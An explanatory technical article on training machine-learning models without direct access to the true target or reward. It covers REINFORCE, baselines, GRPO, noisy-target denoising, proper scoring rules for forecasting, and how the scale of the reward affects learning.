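# Training machine-learning models when the true target value is unknown

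## What does a training step need to know about the right answer?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs are useful. In supervised training, a program compares the model's output for an example with a target, the value the output should have matched, and each change to the parameters is based on such a comparison. Reinforcement learning uses a number called the reward, which measures how well the model's action turned out, instead of a target.

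Both descriptions assume that the target or the reward is available, but often it isn't. A company that wants to predict what houses are worth has only their sale prices, which also depend on how many buyers there were that month. A laboratory that wants a language model to write sound arguments may have nothing better than another model's evaluation of them. The true value is the quantity the designer cares about, whether or not anyone observes it. A proxy is an observable quantity used in its place during training. How well a proxy can replace the true value depends on what a single training step uses, which a little algebra shows for the standard methods.

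### The target in a supervised step

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses house prices as its running example. In the simplest version, the model predicts a price ŷ from one input, the floor area x, using the rule ŷ = w·x + b, where w and b are the model's parameters. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss for numerical predictions is the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the target, here the sale price.

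To improve the model, a program computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. The chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = (ŷ − y) × (gradient of ŷ).

The prediction changes by x for each unit of w, and by 1 for each unit of b. The step is therefore

w ← w − η(ŷ − y)x and b ← b − η(ŷ − y),

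where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that the engineer picks.

Suppose area is measured in hundreds of square metres and price in hundreds of thousands of dollars, with w = 1, b = 0.5 and η = 0.1. For a house of 200 square metres, the model predicts 2.5. The house sold for 3.5, so ŷ − y = −1. The step raises w by 0.1 × 1 × 2, to 1.2, and raises b by 0.1, to 0.6. The model now predicts 3.0 for the same house, which halves the error.

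If the sale price is unknown, we still have the area and the prediction, but we can't compute the factor (2.5 − y). Without it, we can't tell whether to raise or lower w, or by how much. The direction matters more than the amount, because someone who knew only that the house sold for more than 2.5 could still move w the right way and would only have to guess the size of the step.

Classification has the same structure. Say that a model must sort pictures into cats, chickens and dogs. It computes one score oⱼ for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The target is a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The standard loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ yⱼ log ŷⱼ, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class. Put the softmax into that formula and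 the loss becomes

log Σ exp(oₖ) − Σ yⱼoⱼ.

The derivative of this loss with respect to a score oⱼ is again the prediction minus the target, ŷⱼ − yⱼ. If the picture shows a cat and the model gives 0.2 to cat, 0.3 to chicken and 0.5 to dog, the derivatives are −0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so the step raises the cat score and lowers the other two. If the picture has no label, yⱼ is unknown and these derivatives can't be computed.

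A training step therefore needs something in the target's place, but the algebra works with many kinds of values. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that the cross-entropy formula works just as well when the target is a spread of probabilities, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, as when it is a certain label. The subtraction is the same wherever the numbers came from. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) gives the example of training a model to predict future reward. It first writes the squared-error update as though the true value were available, then acknowledges that it is not and substitutes an estimate built from the reward just observed and the model's own prediction for the next moment.

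The alternative is to provide no target and skip the case, as training code routinely does. In the programs printed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models from human judgements, a label of −100 means that a position has no target. Each position is one token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The code drops the positions labelled −100 before it computes the loss. If every position has that label, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the example does not change the model.

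The same book shows that a training target can fall somewhere between an accurate label and no label at all. One of its models, an outcome reward model, learns to predict at every token whether a worked answer will turn out correct. Nobody has judged the individual tokens, so the code copies the verdict on the final answer onto all of them, and sound reasoning in a failed answer gets the target "incorrect". A process reward model has a label only at the end of each reasoning step, and the code masks the tokens in between.

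### A reward for what the model tried

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over actions. For a language model an action can be a whole answer to a prompt. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy takes action a, and r(a) for the reward that follows. The designer wants the expected reward, Σ π(a)r(a), to be high. Rewards do not depend on the parameters, only the probabilities do, so the gradient of the expected reward is

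Σ r(a) ∇π(a),

where ∇ stands for "gradient of". In this form the sum is useless to a learner that has tried one action, since it contains the reward of every action there is. A fact from calculus rescues it. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), and so ∇π(a) = π(a)∇log π(a). The sum becomes

Σ π(a) · r(a) ∇log π(a).

Each term is now weighted by π(a), the probability that the policy picks action a. The gradient is therefore an average over the policy's own actions, so it can be estimated from samples. If the policy takes one action and receives a reward, the reward times the gradient of that action's log-probability equals the full gradient on average.

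Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. The proof also covers one limited kind of delayed reward, in which a single reward arrives at the end of an episode of many moves. The update then multiplies that reward by the sum of the log-probability gradients of all the moves. One score at the end of a long answer is therefore enough to train on, even though it contains no information about which sentence earned it.

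The update doesn't use the best action, the highest possible score or any derivative of the reward. The reward can therefore come from a person, a game or a program whose workings the learner doesn't know. Williams's theorem requires the rule that generates the rewards to stay the same over time. Training raises the expected value of whatever number the learner receives as r, even if that number is only a proxy for the real goal.

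Reinforcement learning is closer to supervised learning than the vocabulary suggests. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) compare their updates. Supervised training of a probabilistic model follows ∇log π(y) for an answer y supplied by somebody. REINFORCE follows the same expression, multiplied by a weight, for an answer that the model generated itself. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, Shao and colleagues put half a dozen training methods into one such weighted formula. Imitating human-selected answers always has a weight of 1, and the other methods differ in where the answers come from and how they turn scores into weights.

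A model that learns from its own attempts depends on their quality. As Davis and Recht stress, if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, algorithms that learn this way make no progress, however sophisticated the implementation. If correct answers turn up only rarely, the model learns slowly. Take a policy with two actions that picks the right one with probability 0.01. A supervised step uses the right action as its target, and the gradient raising that action's score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With REINFORCE, and a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, the average gradient is 0.01 × 0.99, a hundredth as large. This difference comes from not knowing the answer, and it shrinks as the policy improves.

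### Two actions, and a baseline

A simple example has two actions, A and B, and a single parameter θ. The policy picks B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action is 1 − p for B and −p for A, a case Williams also works out. Action A earns a reward of 3 and B earns 7. The learner has no information that B is correct or that 7 is the highest possible reward. It starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1.

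If it tries B, θ changes by 0.1 × 7 × 0.5 = +0.35. If it tries A, θ changes by 0.1 × 3 × (−0.5) = −0.15, which is the wrong direction, because any positive reward makes the action just taken more likely, even if it is the worse one. But B's larger reward produces a larger change, and each action comes up half the time, so the average change is +0.10 and learning still proceeds, though noisily.

The learner can remove much of the noise by subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from every reward before the multiplication. The difference r − b is called an advantage. With b = 5, trying B gives 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = +0.10, and trying A gives 0.1 × (−2) × (−0.5) = +0.10. The average is the same as before, but the learner now moves towards B whichever action it tries. If every step from here on were the average one, p would pass 0.9 at the 33rd step, even though nobody ever tells the learner that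 B is the right action.

Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged in general, not just with these numbers. It adds to the expected update the term −b Σ π(a)∇log π(a), which equals −b Σ ∇π(a). The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to the gradient of 1, which is zero. This holds as long as b does not depend on the action just sampled. It may depend on the situation, and Ahilan describes the natural choice as the reward that the policy can expect in that situation.

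How much a baseline matters depends on the values of the rewards. With rewards of 1003 and 1007 and no baseline, the two possible first steps would be about −50 and +50. Their average would still be +0.10, but steps that large would derail training before the learner could benefit from it. Williams acknowledged that his 1992 analysis gave no basis for choosing among baselines, and reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with a running estimate works better.

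### The baseline in GRPO

For language models the baseline used to be expensive. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, an established reinforcement-learning method, trains a second model to predict the expected reward, typically about as large as the policy itself. That second model is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the predictions have to be accurate at every token. In *DeepSeekMath* Shao and colleagues replaced it with something much cheaper, which they called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in their experiments, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

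Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, which measures how the answer's score compares with the others in its group. If four answers score 3, 7, 7 and 3, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1.

The group mean includes answer i's own reward, so this baseline does depend on the sampled action, but the dependence is harmless. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that subtracting the group mean gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the mean of the other answers. In the example, the answer scored 7 and the other three averaged 4⅓. The difference is 2⅔, and three quarters of that is 2, the same result as subtracting the full group mean. With groups of fixed size, the factor is always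 the same and can be included in the learning rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the reward's units, but it also changes the objective being optimized. Davis and Recht work out the new objective for yes-or-no rewards. The division also fails when all the answers in a group score the same, because the standard deviation is then zero. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. Either way, the advantages are zero and the question contributes no gradient, whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

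Researchers have since produced many variants of GRPO. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that most of them change one component and keep GRPO's defaults for the rest, and that systematic studies of how the components interact are rare. All the variants still require a score for each answer the model itself wrote, and the scores must differ enough to rank one answer above another.

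### Four ways to lack the true value

In the mildest case, the true value is measured with noise. A house's sale price is its worth plus the effect of chance circumstances in that sale, and a thermometer reading is the temperature plus an instrument error. The noisy value can be used as the target, but the resulting training step will be too large, too small or in the wrong direction, by an amount that varies between examples.

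In other cases, the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong. A verifier, which is a program or model that makes this judgment, can run a piece of code against its tests and report that it failed, but it doesn't supply code that would have passed. REINFORCE can train a model without such a target to imitate, by using the verdict as a reward of 1 for right or 0 for wrong.

Sometimes the true value is known for only part of the data. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. The training code can mask rejected applicants, but then the model learns only from people the bank approved, who may well differ from the rest.

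Some true values are never observed. For example, no instrument measures whether a summary of a long document is good. People can judge the summary, a second model can learn to predict their judgments, or the model that wrote the summary can grade it. Each of these methods produces a number, and the training step uses that number exactly as it would use a measurement. But if the number is wrong, no later observation of the true value will correct it.

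## Can a model learn a value that nobody has observed?

A model can learn the true value even though no training example contains it, if the random errors in the targets average to zero, because the errors they cause in individual training steps then average to zero too. For the same reason, a model can learn the probability of an event from data that records only whether the event happened.

### Errors that cancel

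Suppose the house from the earlier example, with an area of 2 and a predicted price of 2.5, is worth 3.5 but by chance sells for either 1.5 or 5.5, with equal probability. As before, w = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. A sale at 5.5 gives ŷ − y = −3, so the step raises w by 0.6. A sale at 1.5 gives ŷ − y = +1, so the step lowers w by 0.2, which is the wrong direction. On average, w rises by 0.2, the same as with a target of 3.5.

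The general proof is short. Let m be the conditional mean of the target, the average of y over all cases with the same input x. Write ŷ − y as (ŷ − m) + (m − y), square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because m − y averages to zero, which leaves

expected loss = ½(ŷ − m)² + ½(variance of y given x).

The prediction appears only in the first term, so the best prediction is ŷ = m. Since y enters the gradient only through the factor (ŷ − y), the average gradient is (ŷ − m) times the gradient of ŷ. We can therefore replace the target with any random value that has the same conditional mean without changing the expected gradient at any parameter values.

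The loss can't fall below the variance term. Even a model that predicts every house's worth perfectly has a large loss when compared with sale prices, so an engineer can't judge from the training loss alone how close the predictions are to the truth. Noise also increases the amount of data needed. When N independent targets are averaged, the noise adds a squared error equal to its variance divided by N. In the example, the standard deviation of the noise is 2, or $200,000, and averaging over 400 comparable sales would reduce it to 0.1, or $10,000.

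The errors have to average to zero at each input, not just overall. If large houses usually sell for more than they are worth and small ones for less, the errors may average to zero across the city, but the model will learn the premium on large houses as part of their value. More sales won't help, because they only make the estimate of the average sale price more precise.

### Training on pairs of noisy images

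Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) applied this argument to image denoising in *Noise2Noise*, though they called their conclusion "almost trivial from a statistical perspective". A denoiser is a network that takes a grainy picture and outputs a clean one. Engineers usually train it on pairs of grainy and clean pictures, but a clean photograph needs a long exposure, which may be impractical. Noise2Noise instead uses two grainy pictures of the same scene, one as the input and the other as the target.

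The grain in the two pictures must be independent so that the network can't predict the target's grain from the input. The output with the lowest squared error is then the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the input. Training on clean targets leads to the same output. If both pictures had the same grain, the network could reach zero loss by copying its input.

In their main experiments, Lehtinen and colleagues added artificial noise to crops from 50,000 photographs. They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in decibels (dB) that is higher when the output is closer to the clean picture. With Gaussian noise, training on clean targets reached 31.63 dB and training on noisy targets reached 31.61. With Poisson noise, the main kind in real photographs, the scores were 30.59 and 30.57. When the corruption blanked out random pixels, noisy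 targets did slightly better, with 32.02 against 31.85. Noisy targets didn't slow training down either, because the gradient for each weight averages over tens of thousands of pixels. Training did slow down when they blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar errors, but the final quality stayed within 0.1 dB.

Those runs had an unlimited supply of fresh noise. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers limited the data to 2,000 noisy captures and assumed that 19 captures of one scene average out to a clean picture. The conventional approach then covers 100 scenes, each with one noisy input and one clean target. Pairing every capture with every other capture of the same scene turned the same data into 38,000 noisy pairs and raised the score by several tenths of a decibel. Using the 2,000 captures for 1,000 scenes, with two each, raised it by several tenths more. Making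 clean targets was a poor use of the captures because 19 per scene went to removing noise that training averages out anyway, when they could have shown the network new scenes.

Noisy targets do worse than clean ones when the number of training pairs is fixed and the noise has extreme outliers. This happens in Monte Carlo rendering, where a program computes each pixel of an artificial scene by averaging the light along randomly chosen paths. With 860 training images, the network trained on noisy targets scored 0.5 dB below the network trained on clean targets after equal training, and needed twice as much training to match its score of 31.83 dB. But the noisy targets were about 2,000 times faster to produce, so a studio could make far more of them in the same time.

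The choice of loss determines which summary of the targets the model learns. Squared error leads to the mean, and absolute error to the median. Lehtinen and colleagues used the median to remove random text printed over photographs. Each pixel kept its original colour more often than not, so the median was correct, while the mean would have pulled the pixel towards medium grey, the average colour of the text. When random colours replaced most of the pixels, the median failed too, and they needed a loss that approximately finds the most common value. A designer who never sees a clean picture must still know which summary of the corrupted values equals the true value.

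### Targets with the wrong average

Clipping is a simple case where the argument fails. A camera sensor has a maximum reading and records any brighter value as that maximum. This cuts off the upward errors but keeps the downward ones, so the average of many readings is too low.

Any nonlinear transformation has a similar effect. Rendered scenes can contain a few pixels thousands of times brighter than the rest, and engineers often compress the range with a tone-mapping function such as T(v) = v/(1 + v). Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 1. If its noisy values are 0.5 and 1.5, equally often, their mean is 1, but their transformed values average 0.467, which corresponds to a brightness of 0.875. If the noisy values are 0 nine times out of ten and 10 once, their mean is still 1, but the transformed values average 0.091, which corresponds to a brightness of 0.1. A denoiser trained on such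 transformed targets learns to produce pictures that are too dark.

Lehtinen and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the targets untransformed. To stop bright outliers from dominating the loss, they divided the squared error by the square of the network's output, and treated that divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. In *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, Tinits and Mann (2025) found this too weak for a larger model and a more varied set of scenes. They transformed both the output and the target, and looked for functions that keep the resulting bias small.

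The analysis rests on the Jensen gap, the difference between the average of the transformed values and the transform of the average. The gap is at most the variance of the noise times a factor that depends on how sharply the function curves. A function that is nearly straight around the clean values therefore causes little error. Some curvature near the ends of a bounded range is also tolerable, because a noisy value whose mean is close to its minimum or maximum can't have a large variance.

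Tinits and Mann tried 22 combinations of loss and tone mapping on an existing denoiser. The original had learned from reference images with 4,096 light paths per pixel, while theirs used targets with 8. On a test set of 55 scenes, their best model came close to the original when the input was fairly clean, with a relative squared error of 0.038 against 0.025 at 128 paths per pixel. At 4 paths per pixel, its error was 0.61, against 0.048 for the original. The noisy targets may not explain the whole difference, since the new models trained only on outdoor scenes and the test set included indoor ones. Doubling the training data helped in nearly every comparison, but more data can reduce only the error from noise, not the bias from the transformation.

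### A probability as an average of outcomes

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, given everything a forecaster knows. Nobody will ever observe that probability, but if we write the outcome as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the mean outcome is 0.7. The outcome is therefore a very noisy measurement of the probability, and the conditional-mean argument applies unchanged.

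For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. The logarithmic score is the cross-entropy loss, applied to what actually happened. Its expected value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the solution is again p = q. With q = 0.7, different forecasts have these expected results:

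| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.7 |

The last column shows the right-or-wrong reward if any forecast above 0.5 counted as "yes". The reward is the same for forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, so the model learns only which outcome is more likely, not how likely it is. How often the model answers "yes" when sampled doesn't provide the probability either, because training on this reward pushes the model towards always giving the same answer. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.7, a policy that answers "yes" 70% of the time is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always answers "yes" is right with probability 0.7.

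Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probabilities. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to separate two causes of a poor forecast. The forecaster may have missed available evidence, or drawn the wrong probability from the evidence it found. A proper score rewards the best probability given what the forecaster has read, so two forecasters with different information can both be right to report different probabilities.

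### Resolved events as rewards

A language model usually writes its forecast as text, so the probability is an action in reinforcement learning terms. Suppose the model answers the same question four times, with 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. The negative Brier rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, so the update favours 0.9, the most confident forecast. If the event doesn't happen, the update favours 0.5. Over many similar questions where the event happens 70% of the time, the average rewards are −0.25, −0.22, −0.21 and −0.25, so 0.7 earns the highest reward. Each question resolves only once, so the averaging happens across different questions and depends on the model treating similar ones alike.

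Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and about 100,000 machine-generated questions. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date and used the negative Brier score as its reward. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The market's prices were clearly better than the trained model, at 0.151, but simulated bets against them made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, almost entirely on questions where the prices implied a chance between 40% and 60%.

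Rewards based on the log score have worked too. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Training also reduced Qwen3-32B's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.22 to 0.10.

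In both experiments, other software had collected the news in advance. Ye and colleagues instead let the model search for its own evidence, and had it forecast each event on several dates before the outcome was known. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events, which gave 3,965 combinations of event and date. On 230 new events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the model's top answer was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These Brier scores look worse than the others because many questions have more than two possible answers and the score sums the squared errors over all of them. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would score 0.771. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668, so a single outcome can usefully serve as the target for several forecasts.

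The researchers then gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to the same readers. The trained model's articles improved the readers' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models used the same articles, the trained model's forecasts scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, and a smaller part came from finding better evidence.

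### Why the Brier score is weak on hard questions

Many questions, such as who will be the next prime minister of a country, have no fixed list of answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 such questions, which other language models had written from news articles. The model gives one answer and its confidence q that it is right. Under their version of the Brier score, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

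A right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so when the model has little confidence in its answer, being right hardly raises its reward. Suppose its best guess has a chance c of being right and it honestly reports q = c. Its expected reward is then c², which is 0.0025 for a 5% chance. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence always earns 0. The honest guess therefore scores higher on average, but the difference may be too small for the model to learn from.

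Chandak and colleagues found this in practice. After training on the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with nearly zero confidence in about 40% of cases. When they added a reward of 1 for every right answer, the share fell to about 4%. With this addition, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before. The added reward doesn't encourage false confidence, because it depends only on the answer, not on q. The model was more accurate than the one trained on the Brier score alone, and its Brier score was equally good. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's Brier rewards became negative, which is worse than reporting zero confidence every time.

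### Overconfidence from the training method

A proper score guarantees that the true probability has the best expected reward, but not that a training method will find it. GRPO in its standard form moves away from the true probability because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a model's forecasts cluster closely around 0.7. When the event happens, the Brier reward rises with the forecast p at a rate of 2(1 − p) = 0.6. When it doesn't, the reward falls at a rate of 2p = 1.4. The upward push occurs 70% of the time and the downward push 30%, so they balance, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes both pushes the same size, but the upward push still occurs more often, so the forecast drifts towards 1.

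Ye and colleagues derived the general result for any number of outcomes. In large groups, the division has the same effect as dividing each true probability by the spread of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between answers. In their experiments, the division worsened both the Brier and log scores but left the share of correct top answers about the same, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the damage.

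In the Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues saw the same overconfidence. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. The researchers had to add penalties for such text to keep training stable.

Proper scores don't prevent misplaced confidence in ordinary supervised training either. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) used the sum of the log score and the Brier score to train a model that answers multiple-choice questions and can apply its layers up to eight times before answering. Between the first and the eighth pass, the model's average confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on right answers, but also from 0.57 to 0.66 on wrong ones. For questions whose key evidence was missing, the training target was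 an equal probability for every option. The Brier term somewhat reduced the share of these questions that the model answered firmly, from 20.0% to 17.5%.

### Leaked and selected outcomes

Researchers usually use past events with the outcomes hidden instead of waiting for new events, but information about the outcomes can leak. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the input, such as a news article with the wrong date, from leaks through the model's original training data. In both cases the model still learns the conditional mean, but now conditioned on the leaked information. If the input reveals the outcome, the correct probability is 0 or 1, and the model learns to look for information that reveals it.

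Leaks can be common. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer word for word, although they had instructed the question-writing model not to include it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting. They also used fixed monthly archives of news rather than search engines, whose date limits are unreliable because publishers update old articles. Leaks from earlier training are harder to rule out. Some of their training questions concern early 2024, and Qwen3's developers have not published the cutoff date of its training data. Ye and colleagues trained only on events that happened after their model's release.

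Live training avoids leaked outcomes. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 500 questions a day about events due the next day, stored the forecasts, and computed the rewards (negative Brier scores) once the outcomes came in. After eight days of training, all three models had better accuracy, Brier scores and calibration. But the models could search the web freely, including betting sites that publish odds on the same events, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find and copy those odds.

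Selection can bias the targets even when every recorded outcome is correct. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen by the end of the year, each with a true probability of 0.3. By June, 15 have resolved as "yes" because the event has happened, and the other 85 are still open. A model trained only on the resolved questions would learn a probability of 1. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this in their Polymarket test set by keeping only questions whose original closing date had already passed.

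Dropping questions that have no known outcome carries the same risk. *Future-as-Label* discarded every question that its outcome-checking model couldn't resolve with high confidence. Han and colleagues found no outcome in time for about 36% of their questions, because reports came late or events were postponed or cancelled, and left those questions out of training. A model trained this way learns the probabilities of events that resolve on time, and these may be wrong for the rest if postponed events differ.

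## Must the scale and the maximum of the reward be known?

A learner can usually find the best policy without knowing the reward's scale or maximum. The scale still affects how fast it learns, and a few methods need an engineer to supply a range, a maximum or a desired result before they can start.

### Changing the units and the zero point

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected reward by that number, so the best policy stays the best. But it also multiplies the REINFORCE step by that number, because the step is proportional to the advantage. In the earlier example with actions A and B, rewards of 3 and 7 and a baseline of 5 gave a first step of 0.1. Rewards of 30 and 70 with a baseline of 50 give a first step of 1.0, unless the engineer also divides the learning rate by ten. So an engineer who doesn't know the scale of the rewards doesn't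 know which learning rate is sensible.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step does not change the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length T, because every policy gains cT. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, where the learner discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that every action's value then rises by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c for γ = 0.99.

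If the agent can end the episode, the same constant can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of 10 for reaching the exit, which is 20 steps away, and nothing otherwise. A pit is one step away. The episode ends when the robot reaches the exit, falls into the pit or has taken 100 steps.

| Reward | Walk to the exit | Fall into the pit | Circle until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
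| Original | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus 1 per step | 30 | 1 | 100 |
| Minus 1 per step | −10 | −1 | −100 |

With the bonus, circling earns more reward than walking straight to the exit. With the penalty, which an engineer might add to make the robot hurry, the best policy is to jump into the pit. An episode that ends early effectively earns zero for each remaining step, so zero is no longer an arbitrary point on the scale. If the designer also added the constant for the unused steps, all three policies' totals would rise or fall by 100, and walking straight to the exit would be best again. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) counts the missing steps as zeros when averaging rewards over an episode, dividing by the maximum episode length, and reports that this was important.

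Adding a constant to the score of a whole answer is safe, but adding one for every token rewards or punishes length, because the language model's own output determines when the answer ends.

### When the policy must stay close to a reference

Engineers who train language models often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy then maximises

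Σ π(a)r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The best policy under this objective is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. What remains is β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out that a large share of reinforcement-learning algorithms reweight actions exponentially in this way.

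For two answers, the formula reduces to a ratio. The odds of B against A are the reference odds times exp((r_B − r_A)/β). If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, the best policies are:

| Rewards of A and B | β | Best probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 1,003 and 1,007 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 6 and 14 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 3 and 7 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 0.86 |

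Adding 1,000 to both rewards changes nothing, because the ratio depends only on their difference. This is convenient, since a reward model trained on comparisons between answers has no fixed zero point. Doubling the rewards, however, has the same effect as halving β. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to choose B every time at any scale, but with it the scale affects the best policy as well as the speed of learning. A β that suits one reward model may therefore be far too small or too large for another.

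### Clipping and normalising

Scale became a practical problem when researchers wanted one program to learn many tasks. DQN, a 2015 system from DeepMind, learned dozens of Atari games with a single set of training settings, although a point means something quite different in each game. Its network predicts each action's value, which is the total discounted reward expected after taking that action. The training targets for these predictions would be as large as the game's scores, so DQN's designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

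van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain why the size of the targets matters so much to a neural network. Larger targets produce proportionally larger errors. They also require proportionally larger weights in the last layer, and the gradient for the earlier layers contains the error multiplied by those weights. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the earlier layers, for no useful reason.

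Clipping prevents this but changes the task. Most non-zero rewards in Atari games lie outside the clipping range, so an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than eating a pellet. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) notes that in Bowling, a strike looks no better to the agent than knocking down one pin.

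van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the clipping with a method they called Pop-Art. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. The prediction in real units is σg + μ, where g is the network's output. Without a correction, each change to μ or σ would alter all of the network's predictions. With μ = 5 and σ = 2, an output of 1.5 stands for a value of 8. If some large targets then move the estimates to μ = 10 and σ = 8, the same output would stand for 22. Pop-Art therefore rescales the last layer at the same moment, so that the output becomes −0.25 and still stands for 8.

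The engineer doesn't have to know the range of the rewards to normalise targets this way. Each new target updates the running estimates before the network trains on it, so the normalised target can't exceed a limit that depends only on how quickly the estimates adapt. If each new target has a weight of 1/10,000 in the estimates, the limit is 100, however large the raw target is.

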